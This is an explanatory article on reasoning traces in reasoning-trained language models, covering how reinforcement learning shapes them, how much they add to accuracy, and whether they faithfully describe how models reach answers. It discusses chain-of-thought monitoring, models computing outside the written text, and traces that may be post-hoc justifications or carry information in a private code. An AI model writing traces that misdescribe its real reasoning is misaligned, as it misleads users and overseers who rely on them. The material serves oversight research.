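# Reasoning traces in reasoning-trained language models as accounts of their decisions

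## How reasoning-trained models come to write before they answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. Since 2024, AI companies have also trained such models to write a long working text before they answer. This training consists mostly of reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model trained this way is a reasoning-trained model. Its working text is called the reasoning trace, or trace, and researchers also call it the chain of thought. The answer the user receives is called the final reply.

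Readers can easily take a trace as an account of why the model answered as it did, because it is mostly ordinary prose that starts from the question and ends at the answer. How far they are justified in doing so depends partly on how models came to write traces and on what their training rewarded.

Take an invented exam question in medicine:

> A 67-year-old woman has taken warfarin, a blood thinner, for years. Her INR, a blood test whose value rises as blood clots more slowly, has stayed in its target range of 2 to 3. Six days ago she started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a urinary infection. Today her INR is 6.1. Her liver tests are normal. What best explains the result?
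>
> A. She has missed doses of warfarin.
> B. She has eaten more green vegetables.
> C. The antibiotic has slowed the breakdown of warfarin.
> D. She has new liver disease.

An equally invented trace for it could run as follows:

1. An INR of 6.1 is far above the target, so her blood is clotting too slowly.
2. Missed doses, or more vitamin K from green vegetables, would lower the INR, so A and B do not fit.
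3. Liver disease can raise the INR, but her liver tests are normal, so D is unlikely.
4. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, and she started it six days ago.
5. The answer is C.

The final reply might then be: "C. The antibiotic has increased the effect of her warfarin." Real traces are usually much longer. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

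### Next-token generation

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is a product of such single steps, where the bar means "given":

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

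A model that answers immediately samples its answer from P(answer | question). If it writes a reasoning trace first, it samples the answer from P(answer | question, trace) instead. The trace is then part of the input from which the model computes its answer, much as if someone had typed it into the question.

Writing before answering helps because of how the models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which the computation for each token runs through a fixed stack of layers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a model that must answer in a single pass through the stack cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. Each token of working text adds another pass, and the text also stores intermediate results that later passes can use.

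Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a further restriction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Inside a transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a late layer back down to an early one. It can return to the early layers only as text, when the token produced at the top is fed back in at the bottom. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make a related point about search in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. In a search, the next move and the moment to stop both depend on what has been found so far, and a single pass cannot keep going until a condition is met. They cite a theoretical result that an idealised transformer with t(n) written steps on an input of length n can simulate any computation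 that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) t(n) steps.

These arguments cover hard problems but don't establish whether a model needs the text for an easy one. The warfarin question may well be easy enough to settle in a single pass. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write out its steps and merely tending to do so, and they add that even on hard tasks some of the relevant computation may never appear in the text.

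### From scratchpads to trained traces

The "scratchpad" of Nye and colleagues was an early version of the idea. They trained models on sums that showed the working taught in school. For 29 + 57, the training text first adds 9 and 7, records a 6 and a carry of 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and only then gives 86. A known algorithm generated the steps, so they were guaranteed to be correct, and the model learned to produce similar steps.

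In 2022, researchers showed that large models would write out steps without any such training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that a user gives to the model, and the model continued in the same way. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step." Their procedure has two stages, which makes the feedback visible. The first prompt gets the model to write its working. The second contains the original question, that working and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. On one set of arithmetic problems, this procedure raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

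Prompted traces like these come from models whose developers never trained them to work this way. Korbak and colleagues note that training has pushed such models towards text that looks helpful and harmless, and that their traces are under the same pressure as everything else they write. In the reinforcement learning of reasoning-trained models, by contrast, the trace counts mainly as a means to a rewarded answer. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the numbers inside the network, which training also shapes only through their effect on the result.

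The first widely known model of this kind was OpenAI's o1. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), reported that accuracy kept improving both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on the trace, but described the training only in outline. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller account of how it trained a comparable model, in the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and released the model for anyone to download. A version of the report appeared in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training method in enough detail to follow step by step.

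### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained on worked solutions for this purpose. DeepSeek used a fixed template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without specifying what the reasoning should contain.

For each question, the model first wrote 16 outputs, each with its own trace and answer. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the outputs differed, and only some ended in the right answer.

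DeepSeek then scored every output with fixed rules. The accuracy reward depended only on the answer. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final result with the known solution, and for a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between the correct tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

Next came a comparison within the group. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns the reward rᵢ of each output into an "advantage", which measures how far that output stands above or below the others for the same question:

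Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose the warfarin question were in the training set and 4 of the 16 outputs ended in the correct answer, C. Suppose also that all 16 had the right format, and that a correct answer and the right format each earned one point. The four correct outputs would score 2 and the other twelve would score 1. The mean would be 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output would have an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 had ended in C, they would all have the same score, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

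Finally, the training program adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outputs with a positive advantage became more probable and those with a negative advantage became less probable. A cap limited how much any one update could gain from a single output, and a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each using 512 outputs for 32 questions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer.

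The most important point for reading a trace is that each output gets a single advantage, which applies to the trace as well as the answer. Guo and colleagues write that the reward is "only based on the correctness of final predictions". An output that guessed C would get the same +1.73 as the sound trace above, and so would one that gave a false reason in step 4 but still ended in C. The format reward doesn't prevent this, since any text between the tags would satisfy it. Over many questions, false steps that lead to wrong answers will tend to become less common, so the reward does have some indirect effect on the quality of the steps. But it doesn't compare the trace with the computation that produced the answer, so it doesn't penalize a trace that misdescribes that computation if the answer is right.

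R1-Zero's traces show the effects of this freedom. Some mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek found them hard to read. In one trace, the model stopped midway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had learned to re-examine its work, and passages with "wait" did suddenly become more common during training. The increase is evidence that the model developed a habit of writing such passages, which presumably went along with more correct answers. Neither the increase nor the reward shows whether anything like a sudden insight took place inside the network when the model wrote that sentence.

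DeepSeek gave R1, the model it released for general use, further training to make it readable. The company first trained it on thousands of examples with a conversational style of reasoning. It then added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. After another round of training on selected examples, it ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which other models scored the answers to general requests. One model scored helpfulness from only the final part of the output, while another scored safety from the trace as well. The smooth, human-sounding prose of an R1 trace is thus partly a product of training for that style, and is little evidence of whether the trace is a true account. None of the added rewards tested whether the trace was true, though they may have affected this.

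### The raw trace, its summary and the final reply

The text that users see under a heading such as "thinking" often differs from what the model wrote. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the raw trace and showed a model-generated summary. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the raw trace for signs of misbehaviour. For that monitoring, OpenAI had to avoid training the model to make its trace follow company policy or user preferences, and it did not want to show users a trace without that training.

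By late 2026 this had become the usual arrangement. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states in its documentation page *Thinking* that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI bills customers for the tokens of the trace, including those of GPT-6.2 Astra, but does not show them. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series, states that customers pay for the full trace but can see only a summary. One motive is to stop competitors from training models on the traces, which Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives as the reason the company encrypts them.

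If the raw trace on the warfarin question had included a remark that the patient's doctor already suspected C, and a second model's summary of the trace left it out, a reader of the summary could not tell which model had omitted it. The reasoning model writes the final reply after the trace and with the trace in its input, but training shapes the reply for the person who will read it. OpenAI said it taught o1 to carry useful ideas from the trace into the answer, and DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final reply alone. A sentence in the reply such as "The antibiotic has increased the effect of her warfarin" may therefore be a fair extract from the trace or a justification the model composed for the reader.

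These differences determine which experiments outsiders can run. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow the full range. With R1, a researcher can read the raw trace, delete a step, let the model continue from there, and record the activity inside the network. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also provides its raw trace, which the company's hosted models do not, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on. With hosted models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, an outsider can add a cue to the question and see whether the final reply changes, but cannot read or edit the raw trace. Anthropic has added a further restriction on Fable 5.2, where a user who alters earlier messages in a conversation and sends back the encrypted trace gets an error unless they let the system drop the trace. Only the developers of the most capable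 hosted models, and people they give access to, can read those models' raw traces.

Most testing ignores the trace. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of language models in medicine, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning from the process that leads to it, and finds that the great majority of work measures the outcome. On the warfarin question, that means counting how often a model picks C. The trace raises three other questions. The first is whether it improves the answer, or whether the model would pick C just as often if it had to answer at once. The second is whether it reflects how the model reached C. The model might have picked C even without step 4, or because of something in the question that doesn't appear in the trace. The third is whether a doctor can rely on the trace's claims that this antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and that C follows.

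## What written steps add to accuracy

The contribution of a trace is the difference between two accuracies on the same set of questions:

contribution = accuracy with a trace − accuracy without a trace

Suppose a model answers the same 200 medical questions twice. It gets 170 right (85%) when it writes traces and 150 right (75%) when it has to answer immediately, so the traces add 10 percentage points. Comparing the answers question by question might show that it got 140 right both times, 30 only with a trace, 10 only without one, and 20 neither time. The 10-point gain is then the net effect of 30 answers that the traces improved and 10 that they made worse. With only 200 questions, the standard error of this estimate is about 3 points, so the true gain could easily be 5 or 15.

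Of the 170 questions that the model got right with a trace, it also got 140 right without one. A doctor who reads one of those 170 traces is therefore probably reading text that the model did not need to answer correctly.

Some models have a switch that turns the trace off, but they can still write out their working in the final reply, so comparing the two settings measures what a long trace adds to shorter written working. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 a ready-made trace containing only a statement that the thinking was over. With a limit of about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems, compared with 28.9% with its normal trace. It still wrote out a solution, and with so few tokens, a short solution was more useful than the start of a long trace.

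A stricter test allows the model no written working, either in a hidden trace or in its reply before the answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports such tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The instructions required the final answer "as the very first token" of the reply, and token counts confirmed that the model had written no hidden trace.

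### Dependent steps and fixed depth

The main theoretical reason to expect written steps to improve accuracy, which Nye and colleagues gave for their scratchpad, is that one pass through a fixed stack of layers can perform only a limited number of dependent steps. To go further, the model has to write down an intermediate result or send it through its layers again in a loop.

If a ball is under one of five cups and there is a long list of instructions for rearranging the cups, carrying out the instructions one at a time will find the ball in as many dependent steps as there are instructions. It is quicker to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one instruction remains. With this method, 8 instructions take 3 rounds and 1,000 take 10. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network of fixed depth will have too few layers once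 the list is long enough. Some other problems have no known shortcut like this. One is working out the output of a logic circuit in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) turned this into theorems in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Earlier work, partly their own, had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Most computer scientists believe that the five-cup problem lies outside this class, though nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal asked how much the class grows when the model may write steps first, and found that the answer depends on how many:

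- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading of the input. The five-cup problem is one of these.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

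In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, essentially by writing down the value of each gate in turn. When they trained small transformers on rearrangement and circuit problems, written steps raised accuracy sharply, especially in networks with few layers.

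These theorems describe an idealised network whose input can grow without limit while its number of layers stays fixed, and whose internal numbers have limited precision. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The claim that answering at once is strictly weaker also depends on unproved conjectures, at least under the more realistic assumptions about precision. A real model with a hundred layers can do many rounds of merging, so it could in principle follow the ball through a very long list in one pass.

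### Where the gain is large and where it is small

If depth is what matters, written steps should help most with calculation and formal logic, and least with questions that depend on knowledge. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found roughly this pattern in the models of that time, which wrote steps because they were prompted to. Its literature review covered 4,642 conference papers, of which 110 compared answers with and without written steps, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from written steps was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

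They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Written steps raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and up to 41.6 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They made little or no difference on questions of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects from law to physics, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

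Sprague and colleagues also split the work on formal problems into planning, where the model turns the question into equations or logical statements, and execution, where it solves them. Written steps helped mostly with execution, which involves long chains of dependent steps. But a model did better still when it wrote only the plan and passed it to an ordinary solver. They add that even the small gains on other problems may overstate how much written steps help, since a model that writes more also computes more. A fair comparison would give direct answers the same amount of computation, for instance by combining several attempts.

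The split between symbolic and other questions has exceptions. One exception is a set of questions about legal arguments, where written steps improved accuracy even though the questions aren't mathematical. Sprague and colleagues attribute the gain to the amount of reasoning the questions require, an explanation that sounds right but is close to circular.

The gains from written steps changed more in size than in pattern with reasoning-trained models. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team each give scores for one model with thinking switched off and on.

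| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | Gain | Qwen3-235B-A22B, off → on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 → 61.3 | 38.0 | 40.1 → 85.7 | 45.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 82.2 → 96.2 | 14.0 | 91.2 → 98.0 | 6.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.0 → 78.2 | 10.2 | 62.9 → 71.1 | 8.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions about form) | 90.8 → 93.2 | 2.4 | 83.2 → 83.4 | 0.2 |

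Both models could still show their working in the reply with thinking off, so these figures probably understate how much written steps of any kind contributed to the mathematics scores. The gain also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. In the two mathematics rows, Qwen3 gained 46 points on the hard set and 7 on the easier one, where it had little room to improve.

By 2026, that ceiling applied to many of the standard tests. In the strict tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 97% on GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, without writing any steps. A trace can therefore add at most 3 points on a kind of problem where Sprague and colleagues had measured gains of up to 67. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 89% without working, which leaves at most 11 points for a trace. Written steps could add much more on sudoku, crosswords and KenKen, a number puzzle in which each row, column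 and block constrains the others. Astra scored only 31%, 24% and 15% on these puzzles. The tests do not include Astra's scores with a trace, so they give only an upper limit on the gain.

### When writing more lowers accuracy

In the invented exam, 10 answers were right only without a trace, and researchers have found types of tasks where such losses outweigh the gains. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks among those that people do worse at when they have to put their thinking into words. In one, the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to judge whether new strings follow them too. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model, scored up to 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. People tend to pick up such patterns without being able to state them, and a model that commits to an explicit rule may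 well choose the wrong one.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models of 2025 became less accurate as their traces got longer. In the simplest, the model has to count the fruits when someone has an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant probability about the apple's variety. With more room to reason, Claude models increasingly tried to use the probability. OpenAI's o-series models mostly ignored such distractions, but they were more likely to mistake a simple question for a famous problem it resembled and apply the famous solution. On another task, predicting students' grades, some models with longer traces moved away from the sensible guess that hours of study matter most and relied more on factors that were less correlated with grades.

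Writing steps can also fail when a problem needs more steps than the model learned to write. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters (adjustable weights) to track whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. One copy learned to write the state after each flip and another to answer at once. Both were perfect on the lengths they trained on, and both were then tested on up to 100 flips. After training on at most 10 flips, the copy that wrote steps got 12.4% right and the other 54.7%, on a question where guessing gives 50%. A score so far below chance suggests that many of the long traces broke down before they reached a usable answer. After training on up to 40 flips, writing steps gave the higher score, 64.4% against 59.6%. On a harder task, where the model had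 to track several variables that affect one another, it scored 87.8% with steps and 2.2% without after the same amount of training.

Within a set of ordinary questions, wrong answers also often come with longer traces. Hard questions tend to produce both, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length reduces accuracy. The experiments above avoid this problem by comparing the same tasks under different conditions.

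### Whether the gain comes from what the steps say

A gain in accuracy from written steps shows that the text helped, but not that it helped by being true, or even by meaning what it appears to mean. Researchers have tested this by removing the text's meaning and measuring how much of the gain remains.

The most radical way to test what written steps add is to replace them with filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The model could not solve the harder cases when it answered at once, but it could when it first produced a row of dots. The dots are the same whatever the list contains, so they cannot record any intermediate result.

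Filler tokens can still help because each one gets its own column of computation through the transformer's layers, and later tokens can look up what these columns hold. One column could check some of the triples while the next checks others. This makes the computation wider but not deeper, since every column has the same number of layers. Filler can therefore help with a problem that splits into many small checks, but it cannot take a model of fixed depth beyond the class TC⁰. The model learned to use the dots only from specially constructed training data, which also included written steps that could be carried out in parallel. Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler.

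GPT-6 Astra scores higher on some tests when filler text is added to the question, even if it must answer immediately. In some quick additional runs, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question. Adding 500 numbers raised the model's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points, from 77.1%, and its score on graduate-level science by 3.7 points. On a test of numerical strategy, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points. Astra did not write the numbers itself, and the runs do not show what it computed while reading them. Still, the gain in mathematics shows that part of what a trace adds to a current model's accuracy there could come simply from having more tokens.

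Another way to remove the meaning is to train models on traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) used mazes because a standard search algorithm can solve one and record every move it considers, producing a trace that a program can check line by line. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to write such a record and then the path. Even when trained only on correct records, the models often wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. The researchers then trained a model on mazes paired with records from other mazes. It found paths about as well as the model trained on the right records, and it did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

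A similar mismatch occurs in mathematics even when no one has tampered with the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which the model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The trace never mentions a correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

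Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that most of the 14 reasoning-trained models examined sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could understand, especially on hard questions, before giving a clear final reply. The Claude models were the exception. When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its trace, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped the model answer correctly. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less legible traces were neither more nor less accurate than its more legible ones. The illegible passages may partly be leftovers of training that don't help and do little harm.

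In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. Reinforcement learning favours additions that make the right answer more probable, whether or not they form a valid argument. Text that looks like an argument may therefore help for reasons unrelated to the argument, and apparent nonsense would work as well if it had the same effect on the network. On this view, traces resemble human reasoning because the models learned from human text, and the resemblance is little evidence of how the traces work.

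This is a strong case against inferring meaning from usefulness, but it is weaker as a description of what large models normally do. The maze models were small, had never learned a human language, and wrote in a code of a few symbols. A model trained on trillions of words of human text has already learned to treat "the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin" as a reason to expect a higher INR, and reinforcement learning can use that connection without having to create a new one.

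In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Dacheng Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on long worked solutions that they had damaged in various ways. When all the solutions ended in wrong answers, the model was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on correct solutions. Accuracy fell much further when they shuffled the steps or deleted some of them. The model evidently didn't need correct content in its training examples, but it did need each step to lead to the next. This is evidence against the idea that any text of the right length would work.

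Filler dots can give a model more parallel computation, but according to the theory of depth, a long calculation in which each result depends on the last requires some problem-specific information to pass through the text. On such problems, the trace must therefore contribute to the calculation, though the information need not be in plain English. A model could in principle carry it in a private code or in its choice between two synonyms. Researchers cannot determine from accuracy figures how far a model relies on a particular sentence, so they test this more directly by deleting or changing steps in a finished trace.

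### Recurrent depth

If written steps help by giving the model another pass through its layers, a designer can also provide the extra pass without any text. This is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is a looped transformer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026. It has 22 blocks of layers, and every token goes through all of them twice. This gives it an effective depth of 44 blocks, but it stores weights for only 22. Ouro-Thinking, from the Chinese company ByteDance, sends each token through 48 blocks four times, for an effective depth of 192. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and in some versions the model sets the number of passes for each token.

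Looping seems to help with much the same tasks as written steps. Raschka describes a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters whose users could choose the number of loops. Its performance on common-sense sentence completion largely levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more. In another study from that year, repeating the layers barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. Both results fit the pattern Sprague and colleagues found for text, in which more computation helps a model use stored information but adds little when a question only requires recall.

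A fixed number of loops still gives a model a fixed depth. Going through the layers twice doubles the depth at each token, whereas a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 1,000 passes in a row. Looping can therefore replace short stretches of working more easily than long ones. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later showed that a looped transformer can solve problems like the five cups if the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The number of rounds needed to merge instructions in pairs grows at the same rate.

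Some designs go further and loop from one token to the next. Raschka reports on the "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026, which feeds the final internal state for one token into the computation for the next, along with the token itself. Late results can then return to the early layers without being written as text, which removes a restriction that Korbak and colleagues described. A one-billion-parameter model with this change wrote shorter traces on mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. Its traces were no longer shorter after it was trained to follow instructions, so it is too early to say how the design would affect a large commercial model.

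Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka thinks it is highly likely but doubts that it explains much of Astra's strength. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra has at most about twice GPT-4's depth per token, even counting any recurrence, and most of its improvement at solving problems without written steps would need another explanation.

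### Problems solved without written working

Part of that explanation seems to be that models make better use of each pass as they get better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a trace improves as a model's perplexity falls before reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. Some architecture changes also improve reasoning without a trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link between perplexity and reasoning without a trace, and argues that every leading company should publish both figures for its models. Lower perplexity is a main goal when developers train larger models, so models are likely to keep getting better at reasoning without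 a trace even if nobody sets out to improve that ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured this growth in its tests of new models before release. On 2 December 2026 it published a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One test gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. A problem's difficulty was the estimated time a student good at mathematics competitions would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model AISI had tested solved problems of about 6 minutes.

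The minutes measure how hard the problem is for a person. They don't mean that Astra silently worked for 40 minutes or went through the steps a student would. A model that has seen many competition problems may recognise a problem's type at once and skip much of what a student has to work out. An estimate based on mathematics alone may also be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

The strict tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* show roughly how poorly the model performs without written steps. They cover 37 sets of tasks, from mathematics and science to puzzles and programming, and measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length, in time taken by people, at which a curve fitted to the model's falling success rate crosses 50%. Astra's horizon was around 15 to 24 minutes for competition mathematics, depending on the method of calculation, but only about a minute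 and a half for sudoku and 15 to 32 seconds for KenKen. The median across the 16 sets that gave a usable figure was 2 to 3 minutes.

The researchers struggled to estimate a single horizon for all the tasks together because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, which left too little variation to fit the curve well. When they used only the 31 sets with short answers, they got a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the range of uncertainty. They then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. One commenter objected that this builds the answer into the data. The researchers replied that a model that fails short KenKen puzzles would surely fail very long ones, but conceded that the method was not very principled. Their rough guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes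 to an hour.

For someone reading a trace, the differences between tasks matter more than the overall figure. A long trace from Astra on a large sudoku probably contains steps the model needed to solve it. The model may write an equally careful trace for a school arithmetic problem, or for a science question it can answer correctly nine times out of ten without written steps, even though its accuracy would be nearly the same without one.

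## What it would mean for a trace to be a faithful account

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace correctly describes what produced the answer. A model that can answer the warfarin question without written steps may still have used the steps it wrote, or it may have reached C immediately and then produced an explanation to fit. The trace could be word for word the same in both cases, but it would be faithful only in the first.

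Researchers were arguing about the term "faithful" before reasoning-trained models existed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the actual basis for the prediction. A convincing explanation that misdescribes that basis may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

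People cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and anyone else can judge only how convincing it is. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help users by showing them when the model is right, but they are entirely unfaithful because they have nothing to do with how the model decided.

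A trace is sound if its steps are true and its conclusion follows from them by the standards of the field. Nwadike and colleagues call this validity, and point out that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. A pharmacist can use a reference book to check whether the warfarin trace is sound, but would need evidence about the model to check whether it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful a kind of explanation is, and on which tasks and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the process it explains leaves something out, so a critic can always find inputs for which it is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a test of an explanation is worthless unless the explanation could fail it.

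### Causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues set a more exact standard, by which an explanation is faithful if it describes a correct "causal abstraction" of the computation behind the output. A causal abstraction is a simple model of causes and effects that responds to interventions as the more complicated system does. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who developed the theory, write of such models as "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details.

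Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone explains that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. A researcher can test this by running the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copying the internal state that supposedly holds the first sum from the second run into the first run. If the explanation is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted measures how good the explanation is. If all of them do, the explanation is an exact abstraction of the network; otherwise it is an approximate one.

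The explanation of the sum can be correct at its own level of detail without mentioning individual neurons. Similarly, Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to describe every inner computation. The warfarin trace can leave out how the model recognised the drug's name, but it must include anything that decided the answer, such as a remark in the question that the patient's doctor suspects C. Between these extremes the standard is vague, because Barez and colleagues set no threshold for how important a factor must be for the trace to have to mention it.

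Swapping internal states requires access to the model's internals. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness using only the model's behaviour. Under this definition, the rule stated in the trace should match what the model does when the question changes. If the antibiotic was decisive, the model should stop choosing C when the patient takes an antibiotic that has no effect on warfarin. This definition is easier to test but weaker, since a model could behave as the stated rule predicts while computing its answer another way.

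### The four conditions

Barez and colleagues break their standard down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the written reasoning. A justification composed for an answer that the model had already reached for other reasons fails this condition, however logical it is.
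- Completeness: the trace includes all the critical causes of the conclusion.
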